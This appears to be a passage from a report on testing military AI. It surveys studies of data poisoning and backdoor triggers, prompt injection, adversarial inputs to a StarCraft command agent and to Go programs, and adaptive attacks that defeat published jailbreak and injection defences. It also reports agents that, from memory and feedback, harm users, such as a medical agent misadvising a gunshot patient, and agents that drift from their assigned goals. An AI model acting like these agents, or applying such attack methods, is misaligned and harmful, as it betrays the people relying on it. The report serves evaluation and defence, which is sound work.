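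Decoys and sensor spoofing are the oldest form of manipulation. A dummy launcher, a heat source under a tarpaulin or a ship that broadcasts a false identity gives the sensor a real signal that misrepresents what is there. The enemy has to be within view or radio range, but it needs no access to the software and may not even know that the other side uses any.

Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in what a system learns from or remembers. To poison training data, an enemy has to get material into a collection that somebody else will use, such as the public web or the output of a labelling contractor. Much of the concern is about backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13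 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

On this evidence, the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned already trained models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. However, making a model produce gibberish is a crude effect, and 250 documents may not be enough to plant a behaviour as specific as misreporting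 one class of ship. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000 words could be any of eight trillion combinations, and the National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable. They suggest that testers plant their own backdoor and check whether the system's monitoring detects when the backdoor is triggered.

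An enemy can also manipulate systems that learn in service, because it supplies some of the data they learn from. It can do this without supplying any false data. Suppose a system estimates the chance that a type of contact is harmless from its own record, as $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ harmless passages out of $n$. The enemy sends a converted trawler through the strait forty times without laying a mine, and officers correctly confirm each passage as harmless. The system then estimates the chance that the forty-first passage is harmless at 41/42, or about 98 percent, even if the trawler is now laying mines. Poisoning feedback in this way takes vessels and time. An agent's memory can be quicker to corrupt, since one false report may be enough if the agent stores it as background and uses it to interpret later reports.

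In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads as data. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Richard and colleagues point out that checking an input's format or permitted range does not make it safe, since a hostile sentence can be well formed. The attacker has to place the text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a message to an allied reporting network.

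An enemy can use the supply chain to reach a system before its owner has it, perhaps by contributing to an open-source component, tampering with a pretrained model or bribing somebody at a contractor. The National Academies mention that such an enemy can manipulate the test data to keep an important situation out of the tests, so that the system passes and later fails in that situation. Merely reading the training and test data would help an enemy find weak points. In the same chapter, they caution that ordinary flaws in software and networks may be a larger risk than any of these newer attacks.

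### A command agent in StarCraft

Most experiments on altered inputs concern images, but *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on an agent that directed forces. The team, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, used two custom maps in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. On one, TigerClaw, an armoured task force had to get across a dry riverbed with two usable crossings and defeat the defenders. On the other, a model of the Army's training area at Fort Irwin, it had to defend.

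The agent received a 256 by 256 image of the map and 287 other numbers, such as the type and health of each unit. For each of its five groups of units in turn, it chose either to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas. It gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own. On TigerClaw, it also gained 10 for each unit that crossed the riverbed. The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A3C, for about 40 million and 100 million game steps.

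They then put an attacker between the battlefield and the agent. At each step the attacker replaced the observation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

where $L$ measures how far the agent's output departs from the action it would otherwise have preferred. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for every number in the input, which direction increases that departure. Taking only its sign moves every number by exactly $\varepsilon$, as in the pixel example.

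In most cases the agent's median reward over 100 games fell steeply at $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and 0.08. The researchers chose 0.1 as the best compromise between damage and concealment. At that level, the PPO agent on TigerClaw kept sending its forces to parts of the map with no enemy. Its aircraft, which were critical to winning, finished with 2 percent of their health, while the enemy's aircraft finished with 77 percent. On the defensive map, the agent's forces retreated from an enemy they would normally have pursued.

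The attack largely failed on one agent, trained with A3C for TigerClaw, which also played much worse than the others when not under attack. To see whether the algorithm was responsible, the researchers stopped training a PPO agent early, after a million steps, and found it similarly resistant. Both agents tended to choose the same action regardless of small changes to their inputs. Such robustness is of little use to a commander, so evaluators should report a reliability score alongside a robustness score.

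Dabholkar and colleagues showed that two standard training methods gave little protection against a powerful attacker, but their experiment cannot show how a fielded system would fare. The game had nine destinations, and the opposing force followed a script. The attacker had white-box access and could rewrite everything the agent saw, and the agent had no defences.

A later paper, *When Actions Disappear* (2026), describes a different attack on similar agents, in which the attacker removes some of an agent's available actions but leaves its observations alone. The attack was tested in small games, including a simplified form of poker. Training agents with randomly missing actions reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but a second simple defence had no effect. The experiments are not military, but in war an enemy can similarly remove options without access to software, by destroying a bridge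 or jamming a radio link.

### Superhuman Go programs

An adversary can defeat even strong agents, not just undertrained ones in modified games. Programs that play the board game Go have been far stronger than any person for years, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97 percent of games. The researchers trained this opponent solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal numbers, an intermediate level of access known as grey-box access.

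The opponent wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the whole ring. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat this opponent. The trick still worked when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it and beat a range of superhuman programs without using a computer.

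Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then studied whether defences could fix this weakness. They considered Go a favourable case because the rules limit the possible moves and novices can easily learn to avoid the ring. KataGo's developer had already added hand-written examples of the trick to its training. The hardened program never lost to the original opponent. But after further training against the hardened version, using 8 percent as much computation as the defence, that opponent won 92 percent of games.

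The researchers also ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained the program against the latest opponent and then trained a new opponent against the improved program. The final program beat all the opponents from earlier rounds, usually losing only a few percent of games, but still often lost to new ones. The table gives some of the results. A program generally plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and KataGo is superhuman when it examines about 64 or more.

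| How the program was hardened | Opponent | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 | New trick, unrelated to rings | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written examples, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last opponent of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
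| Nine-round arms race | Freshly trained opponent | 512 | 81% |

Replacing the type of network inside the program did not remove the weakness either. Hardening reduced the attackers' win rates at deep search to well below the original 97 percent, and some attacks took more computing to train. But the programs had learned to recognise the examples without learning the general idea, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring with differences that hardly matter to a human player.

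A defence ministry that reruns a library of past attacks on every new version would have approved the arms-race program. The library is still worth having because it catches old weaknesses that return, but a perfect result on it is weak evidence of how the new version would perform against an enemy who has seen it.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Language-model defences have gone through much the same cycle in a shorter time. Developers usually test them on fixed lists of hostile texts. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked twelve published defences by repeatedly proposing hostile texts, scoring them and revising the best. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Depending on the defence, the proposed texts came from gradient calculations, a model trained by trial and error,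 a genetic search or people. More than 500 people took part, through an online competition. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, although developers had originally reported failure rates near zero for most of them.

Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. They let through as little as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95 percent of attacks from the adaptive search. For MetaSecAlign, a model with extra training on examples of attacks, the success rate of attacks rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Three detectors each missed over 90 percent of the adaptive attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, missed 71 percent. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and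 raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. The search got past it 76 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

Some of these attackers had help that an enemy might lack, such as a detector's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with much less help. It could post text where an agent would read it and see whether the attack had worked, but it did not know the user's request or which defence was in place. A second language model studied the record of attempts, guessed at the defence and wrote the next text. PIGuard had blocked all the fixed attacks against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker got through 28 percent of the time.

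Five defences in that test had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent held up against adaptive attacks. Progent limits what an agent may do and doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. Somebody has to specify the intended actions in advance, which suits some tasks better than others. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the material called for, so "pay this invoice" is a safer instruction than "deal with my post".

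*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. It describes a language model trained alongside an attacker, with each adapting to the other. One standard jailbreak method, which has a language model rewrite its requests until they succeed, worked 45.0 percent of the time on the original model and 7.2 percent on the hardened one. For a gradient-based method, the rate fell from 61.6 to 25.3 percent. These improvements are large, but they were measured against established attack methods. Programs in the Go arms race also coped well with every earlier opponent and then did badly against the next one.

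The National Academies report that hardening a system against attack often worsens its performance on ordinary inputs, and that nobody understands this trade-off well, even on standard test sets. A commander may have to choose between a system that performs slightly worse every day and one that fails badly once an enemy works out how to attack it.

### Red teams as a test method

A red team is a group authorized to act as the enemy to find out what a real one could do. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the attempts are not a random sample and the bound for clean test records does not apply to them. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

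A failed attack can still support a narrow claim if the testers record the attackers' access, time, skill and computing power. The Go experiments suggest that such a claim could usefully compare the attacker's computing with the defender's. An opponent that beat the arms-race program had used less than 5 percent of the computing that went into the program, and a requirement could be that no attack succeed with less than a stated share of the defender's computing. The 500 days or so that a single graphics processor needed to train that opponent should not reassure an armed force much, because an organisation with a hundred processors could do the same work in five days. After that training, the opponent was winning over 60 percent of games against the program when it searched 256 positions per move.

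An attack's success also depends on who carries it out. Nasr and colleagues gave a subset of cases to both the automated search and the human competitors. The search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the humans, taken together, succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling red teams exactly how the defence works. A defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret leaks, and testers cannot predict when that will happen.

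Battlefield systems have had little testing of this kind. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls the security risks of such systems in operation "largely unknown" on its page for *SABER*, a 24-month programme to build a military red team for AI. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, DARPA plans four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, nine more against drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

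DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes red-team exercises that each last at least a week. The red team's information varies by trial, from white-box access down to what DARPA calls a hidden box. The team has to consider effects on several sensors at once, and the trials include poisoned data pipelines. DARPA measures how much computing the attacks use and judges the team partly by how much it degrades the decisions of a person supervising the machine.

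SABER should therefore produce much better evidence on vehicles and drones than any laboratory has. It will provide less evidence on command. Its scope excludes language models, cyberattacks on command posts and the development of defences. Results may also take a while, as Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract for the programme only in May 2026.

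### Planted sources at sea

The maritime agent chooses which sources to consult, so an enemy can try to become one of them. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether the contact at dusk is a trawler or a minelayer and considers the two equally likely. It follows the sensible rule of querying the source expected to reduce its uncertainty most. The submarine's sonar is right 85 percent of the time in such cases, so a query would provide about 0.39 bits of the one bit of information the agent lacks. A coastal reporting service, which the enemy set up in the spring, has been right 99 times in 100 about ordinary fishing boats. A query to it appears to provide about 0.92 bits, so the agent chooses the enemy's service over the sonar.

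No component has malfunctioned in this example. The rule is reasonable and the service's record is genuine, but the enemy built that record so that the agent would accept one false report. The enemy can also create the gap in information that the agent tries to fill, for example by jamming the radar in one sector and then having the service report on that sector.

If the service sends prose, that prose can also carry a prompt injection, perhaps one that discourages further queries about the contact. The instruction "Keep the picture up to date" resembles the open-ended requests on which the attacks in *AutoDojo* worked best. Limiting the agent's actions, the defence that held up best in that benchmark, would stop it from sending orders to a frigate but not from writing "trawler" on the map, which it has authority to do. This defence would probably help least with a task whose main output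 is a judgement.

Testing is also harder because the agent may consult different sources under different test conditions. Richard and colleagues observe that changing a condition then alters both the inputs and the result, which makes it more difficult to tell what caused a failure. A tester could add planted sources to only some trials. To learn anything about robustness, the tester would also have to let whoever writes the planted sources see the results and try again.

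Agents that defend an army's networks could also become targets. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes a US Army official who worried that vulnerable agents moving through the Army's networks would give attackers more to attack.

### How much of this carries over to war

People are easy to deceive too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main landing in France would come at Calais. An officer who knew the coastal service's record might well have trusted it, as the agent did. An enemy can fool a staff with or without software, so it isn't obvious that adding software makes things worse. Software that checks every contact against every source may also catch tricks that tired people miss.

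An enemy with a similar model can rehearse a deception on it roughly a million times, which is impossible with an opposing admiral, and a trick that works on one copy is likely to work on the others. People are also quicker to correct. A novice who hears about the ring attack in Go can avoid it from then on, while KataGo's developer added examples to the training for over a year without eliminating the weakness. Any trial comparing staffs with and without the software should therefore pit both against the same determined deceiver. The National Academies found in 2023 that the effect of such attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood.

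The National Academies concluded that existing research considered attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model, and that ordinary security would probably make these impractical against fielded Air Force systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) makes much the same point about laboratory demonstrations. This objection applies to the StarCraft experiment, because an enemy who can rewrite everything a command system receives could do a great deal of damage without a mathematically designed attack.

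Restricting access to a system protects it much less against decoys, planted text and patient manipulation of feedback, because none of these requires a break-in. The National Academies add that attacks developed on accessible models can also work on others, and armed forces now use versions of commercial models that anyone can rent. Once someone had found the weakness in the Go program, a human expert could exploit it without any special access.

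The attacker in *AutoDojo* could see whether each attempt had worked. But an enemy at sea gets only rough feedback, such as whether a patrol aircraft turns away, and may get only a handful of attempts before somebody becomes suspicious. These limits probably lower the success rates considerably, though no published experiment in this group measures by how much.

Using several independent sensors is the most practical defense against deception, and it does make deception harder. If a trick fools each of three sensors 10 percent of the time, independently, it fools all three once in a thousand attempts. But the enemy will look for tricks that fool all the sensors together, such as using a real trawler to carry mines, since it looks, sounds and moves like any other trawler. If one attempt in twenty succeeds this way, all three sensors are fooled about fifty times as often as in the independent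 case. Secure data links don't help with this, because they can establish which sensor sent a report but not whether the scene it observed was staged.

Sensors also help only if the system uses them. In the StarCraft experiment, altering only the map image did almost as much damage as altering all the inputs, while altering only the 287 other numbers did little. The agent still had accurate figures on its units but continued to act on the false image. The maritime agent, likewise, never queried the submarine. Requiring two physically different sensors to agree before the agent writes "trawler" would fix that case, but it would require more queries and leave more contacts marked "unknown". Testers can then measure how well the whole system performs when one sensor gives a false report.

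## Change after a system enters service

A test shows how a system behaved at the time of the test. Armed forces then keep the system for months or years, and its behaviour can change considerably in that time. Engineers call any such change post-fielding adaptation. These changes can have quite different causes, so a test team that knows only that a system "adapts" cannot tell which test results still hold.

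### Six kinds of change

All six can happen to the agent that keeps the naval task group's map.

| Change | Example | Trace in the configuration record |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the agent's language model | A new version number, if the supplier reports it |
| Retraining | Engineers retrain the sonar classifier on this spring's recordings | A new model file with a date |
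| Learning in use | The classifier adjusts itself after every correction by an officer | Slightly different numbers each day, often under one version number |
| Growing memory | The agent stores labels and notes from each watch | None |
| Change in the world | The summer fishing season starts | None |
| Change in use | Officers stop checking the labels | None |

Only the first two reliably produce an entry that would prompt somebody to retest. Learning in use could produce one, because a careful team can save a copy of the model every night, but no single night's change looks like a release. Richard and colleagues point out that teams rerun old tests when a software release is declared. This practice offers no method for a system whose behaviour has changed although its configuration has not.

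A change in operating conditions can make test results invalid even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an unchanged self-driving car that stays in the same city from winter into summer. The car then encounters rain, darkness, glare and traffic in different proportions.

The same can happen at sea. Suppose the agent passed 3,000 trials in winter without a failure, and 150 of them involved small boats. For the winter mixture, the rule of $3/n$ bounds the failure rate at 0.1 percent. In summer, 40 percent of contacts are small boats. The trials bound the failure rate on small boats only at 3/150, or 2 percent, so the bound for the summer mixture is 0.4 × 2 percent, or 0.8 percent. This is eight times the winter bound, although the system has not changed. Testers who recorded which trials involved small boats can bring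 the bound back to 0.1 percent with another 1,050 small-boat trials without a failure, but those who kept only the overall score would have to start again.

Changes in how a system is used are harder to notice because they occur in the people using it. Suppose the agent mislabels 2 percent of contacts and the officers catch 80 percent of the mistakes, leaving 0.4 percent of contacts wrong on the map. After six quiet months, the officers check less and catch only 40 percent of the mistakes. The share of contacts left wrong triples to 1.2 percent. A test of the software alone would give the same result as before.

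### What old evidence is worth after an update

New model versions are at least easy to notice. If the agent has completed its 3,000 trials without a failure, the season hasn't changed, and the supplier updates the language model, how much do the trials show about the new version?

On a strict view, tests of an earlier version show nothing about the safety of an updated one. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, holds that any change to the code invalidates statistical evidence of safety. It cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. On the strict view, the fleet would have to repeat those miles after each update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires that the tests use the same version of the software. It says that reusing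 earlier data is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work. An engineer can read a change to ordinary software and argue, for example, that a new map colour doesn't affect the sonar. But retraining may slightly alter every number in a network, and engineers have no comparable way to read the result.

The strict view discards too much evidence in some cases. If an update corrects one spelling, the old trials surely still provide some evidence. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, develops a conservative way to use an old system's failure history when its replacement is thought to be better. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that extends this approach to self-driving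 cars, assuming that the change was an improvement. These methods are Bayesian, meaning they start from a stated belief and revise it as evidence comes in.

A simplified calculation shows the effect of the belief that an update does no harm. If all failure rates are considered equally likely before testing, 3,000 trials without a failure give a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.1 percent. Let $c$ be the probability that an update does no harm. After $k$ updates without any retest, the probability that the rate is still below 0.1 percent is about $0.95\,c^k$. If $c$ is 90 percent, this probability falls to 86 percent after one update, about 50 percent after six and 27 percent after twelve.

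New trials can restore it. Let $b$ be the failure rate after a harmful update, $n$ the number of old trials and $m$ the number of clean trials on the new version. The odds that the update did harm are then approximately

$$\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{(1-b)^m}{n/(n+m)}$$

The numerator of the second fraction is the chance that a harmed version passes all $m$ trials, and the denominator is the chance that an unharmed one does. If harmful updates raise the failure rate to 0.2 percent, about 800 clean trials bring the claim back to 95 percent. If they raise it to 0.5 percent, about 400 are enough, because more frequent failures show up sooner. Both numbers are far below 3,000.

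The saving depends almost entirely on $c$. With $b$ at 0.2 percent, the team needs about 1,800 trials if it gives even odds that the update did harm, and about 150 if it is 99 percent confident that the update did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* notes that existing frameworks for managing change do not specify how strongly such prior judgements should count. A supplier and a sceptical tester could both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree by a factor of twelve on the number of trials needed. A record of how often the supplier's past updates did harm would help to resolve the disagreement, but a ministry can only build that record by retesting in full for a while.

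Repeating the full set of trials for each monthly update would take 36,000 trials a year. At ten minutes of an officer's time per trial, that is 6,000 hours, or three people working full time. A defence ministry can easily staff this for one agent with one task. But plans take longer to judge than labels. At two hours each, the same number of trials would occupy 36 people, and a claim of one failure in 10,000 would need ten times as many trials. The ministry would also have to find 36,000 realistic cases a year that the supplier had not seen.

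### The pace of updates in military use

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum of 9 January, states that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. It directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The supply arrangements must make deployment within 30 days possible, but the memorandum does not order units to adopt every new model in that time.

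The memorandum treats testing mainly as an obstacle. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the office must report how fast the leading AI projects deploy their systems. The public text sets no minimum amount of testing for a new version, although the classified annexes may. The public text does call for continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days, which could produce useful evidence if someone scores them.

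The memorandum's reasoning is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it gives no data for this comparison. In thirty days, three or four officers could score 3,000 ten-minute trials. That is far too short for anything like the nine months of exercises that DARPA plans against self-driving vehicles in its red-team programme. Such a deadline would therefore leave time to test reliability on ordinary inputs, but very little to test robustness against an enemy.

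Having several suppliers adds to the work. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the May agreements with eight AI companies as placing advanced systems directly in the hands of troops. If each company released one new model a quarter, the department would receive a candidate update about every eleven days. It wouldn't have to adopt them all, but someone would have to decide which ones to skip, preferably on the basis of test results.

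### Memory and the relieving officer

An agent with memory can start to behave differently between software updates. In Richard and colleagues' case, the relieving officer inherits an unmarked mix of observations and inferences. The software is still the version that the testers approved, and the configuration record correctly shows no change, so nobody has a reason to order a retest. But the agent's actions are now influenced by stored labels that did not exist during the tests.

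One stored label can also lead to others. Suppose that at midnight the agent treats the contact it labeled a probable trawler at dusk as a sign of a fishing ground, and labels two more contacts as fishing boats. By morning it infers that boats fish there every night and stops querying the patrol aircraft. If each inference depends on the one before, and is right nine times in ten when that one is right, the third is right about 73 percent of the time.

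Erasing the memory would restore the system that was tested, but it would also remove the continuity the navy wanted. Correcting a single entry is less drastic but may not work. Richard and colleagues cite research in which old and updated memories coexist and the system cannot determine which is authoritative. For example, an officer who deletes the entry for the first trawler may leave the note about the fishing ground in place.

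Memory alone can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, was the same in both tests.

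In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback they had earned, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In over 60 percent of cases, leading 2025 models repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve. One medical agent, whose history showed good feedback for reassurance, told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. A targeting staff that confirms recommendations with a click gives an agent similar feedback. The agent could learn which recommendations officers accept quickly, which may well differ from the correct ones.

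*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested models after building up a memory that contained misleading material and biased user feedback, then removed the memory and repeated the same questions. The rate of unsafe answers dropped substantially. Models were also vulnerable with a more realistic memory system.

Seemingly harmless memories can make an agent's choices worse on unrelated tasks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by storing remarks about a user's private life and then giving the agent a professional task. In one scenario, the stored remark was that the user liked to skim novels. When the agent later had to merge a large product catalogue, this memory pushed it towards a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one. The study measured the share of important settings that became worse than those the agent chose without any memory.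 Across 105 scenarios and eight models, this share was 38 to 83 percent with the personal memories and 5 to 12 percent with neutral ones.

These rates overstate how often the problem would occur in practice, because Dabas and colleagues had a language model rewrite each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. When they gave the agents memories from a different scenario, so that no wording overlapped with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 percent of the effect and GPT-5.4 kept 41 percent. Real tools also seem vulnerable. A scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 608 as having the risky kind of setting, and the researchers induced the effect in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried and in 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

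None of these tasks is military, and whether an agent refuses harmful code matters little if its job is to track ships. But the experiments show that a model's behaviour can still change when its weights, the numbers inside it, are fixed. An agent that queries sensors also has settings, such as how long to wait for the submarine and how many times to ask again. If its memory includes an admiral's complaints about slow answers, Dabas and colleagues would expect trouble with those settings.

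### Goal drift

Memory can also affect an agent's goals. In another case from Richard and colleagues, an agent coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as the situation changes. It might move fuel from a northern brigade to a southern one. This would be appropriate if new intelligence showed the enemy massing in the south. But the agent may have misread the commander's intent and be treating the southern attack, which was meant as a diversion, as the main effort. The order looks the same in both cases, and the units below rearrange their work to fit it.

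Investigators can replay the episode without the intelligence report to test whether the report led the agent to move the fuel. If the agent still moves it, the report was not the reason. If it does not, somebody must still judge whether the report justified the move, which requires knowing what the commander wanted. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of goal drift but no accepted criterion that separates it from sound adaptation.

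Researchers avoid this difficulty by building situations in which only one goal is right. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set one goal, such as maximum profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents then received news and emails that favoured another goal, such as low carbon emissions, but none of these messages told them to change their goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of money that went into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If an agent puts 80 percent into them without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, it scores 0.2.

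Arike and colleagues ran each test 20 times with different random choices of stocks and messages. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a brief statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling the agents that this was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words.

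Newer models withstand this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models mostly from 2025 and found essentially no drift over 30 steps except in GPT-4o mini, one of the original four. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

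When a supplier replaces the model inside an agent, the navy will probably want to keep the agent's memory, so the new model would inherit its predecessor's history. Testers who examine the new model with an empty memory would see the robust behaviour and miss the behaviour inherited through that history. They would have to test each new version with samples of the memory it will receive, which adds another variable to the 3,000 trials.

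The effect depends heavily on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which agents ordered patients in an emergency room and had to put insured patients first. Every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over from a drifting agent in this simulation. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference, and coordinating brigades is presumably harder than both. Short tests do not seem to be able to replace long simulations. Qwen3-235B followed its opening instructions more often than most models when a later user message openly contradicted them, yet it drifted more than most in the long runs. Stronger models have appeared since, and GPT-5.1's results suggest that training can reduce the problem, but this still has to be shown for each new model and task.

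### The dilemma of frozen and changing systems

A ministry could avoid most of these problems by refusing all updates and erasing the memory after every watch. The usual objection is that an enemy would learn to beat such a system. Put together, the two worries make a dilemma with four premises:

1. An enemy learns how a fixed system behaves, and the system's performance falls.
2. A system that changes will behave in ways that its earlier tests did not cover.
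3. New tests take longer than the time between changes.
4. Every system either stays fixed or changes as a whole.

If all four are true, a commander has to choose between a tested system that the enemy can beat and an up-to-date one that nobody has properly tested.

The Go experiments support the first premise, but the program that still lost to new opponents after nine rounds of retraining shows that updating a system does not guarantee its safety. The January memorandum calls for updates to come "faster than the enemy can adapt", but nobody has published evidence that a command system can do this. Freezing a system doesn't keep its test results valid either, because a new enemy tactic changes the mix of cases the system faces, just as the fishing season does. After such a change, the results show only how the system would have performed against the enemy's earlier tactics.

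The second premise is true, but how much it matters depends on the change. An update to one component may leave most results intact, while a few sentences in memory can alter many settings at once.

Whether testing really takes too long depends on how often a system ought to change, and some simple algebra helps here. Suppose the enemy's learning adds $g$ percentage points to a system's error rate each month, and an update removes them. Each update has a probability $q$ of introducing a fault that adds $h$ points until somebody finds it after $\tau$ months. With $T$ months between updates, the average added error and the interval that minimises it are

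$$\frac{gT}{2}+\frac{qh\tau}{T}, \qquad T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2qh\tau}{g}}$$

provided that testers find a fault before the next update. Take an enemy who adds half a point a month, and a one-in-ten chance of a ten-point fault that lasts a month. The best interval is two months, with an average added error of 1 point. Monthly updates do worse, at 1.25 points, because faults arrive more often. Waiting six months gives about 1.7 points.

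If the enemy learns four times as fast, the best interval between updates only halves, to one month. If testers find faults in half the time, the ministry should update more often, about every six weeks. On this model, testing helps make frequent updates worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that treats testing as an obstacle. However, the inputs are invented, and no armed force has published the real ones. An average also hides the worst month, when every headquarters that installed the update has the same fault.

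Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability is a suitable standard for software that classifies vehicles, because people can check the answers, but not for software that produces plans and predictions. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence. Pfaff therefore proposes judging the staff and its software together, by how well they fit their surroundings. They need not succeed every time, just as predators do not need to catch everything they chase. In each decision cycle, commanders would ask whether the system represents the situation intelligibly, whether its explanations are plausible, and whether feedback improves the next round. In Pfaff's view, adaptation then counts as normal behaviour, and trust in the system resembles the trust people place in their own senses.

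This is a sensible way to notice frequent, moderate errors, and it covers changes in how people use a system, which software tests don't detect. It is much weaker on rare and serious errors. The comparison with predators assumes that a miss means only a lost meal. A staff that reviews 20 plans a week would also need 150 weeks, nearly three years, to see the 3,000 cases needed to support a bound of 0.1 percent, and the software would have changed many times by then. Feedback also has to be correct, and a staff may never learn that it misidentified a building.

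### Freezing the parts that act

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because engineers can freeze some parts of a system and let others change. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which the layers responsible for action stay fixed while memory and access to tools adapt. Testers can then evaluate the fixed layers even though the system keeps learning when used against an enemy.

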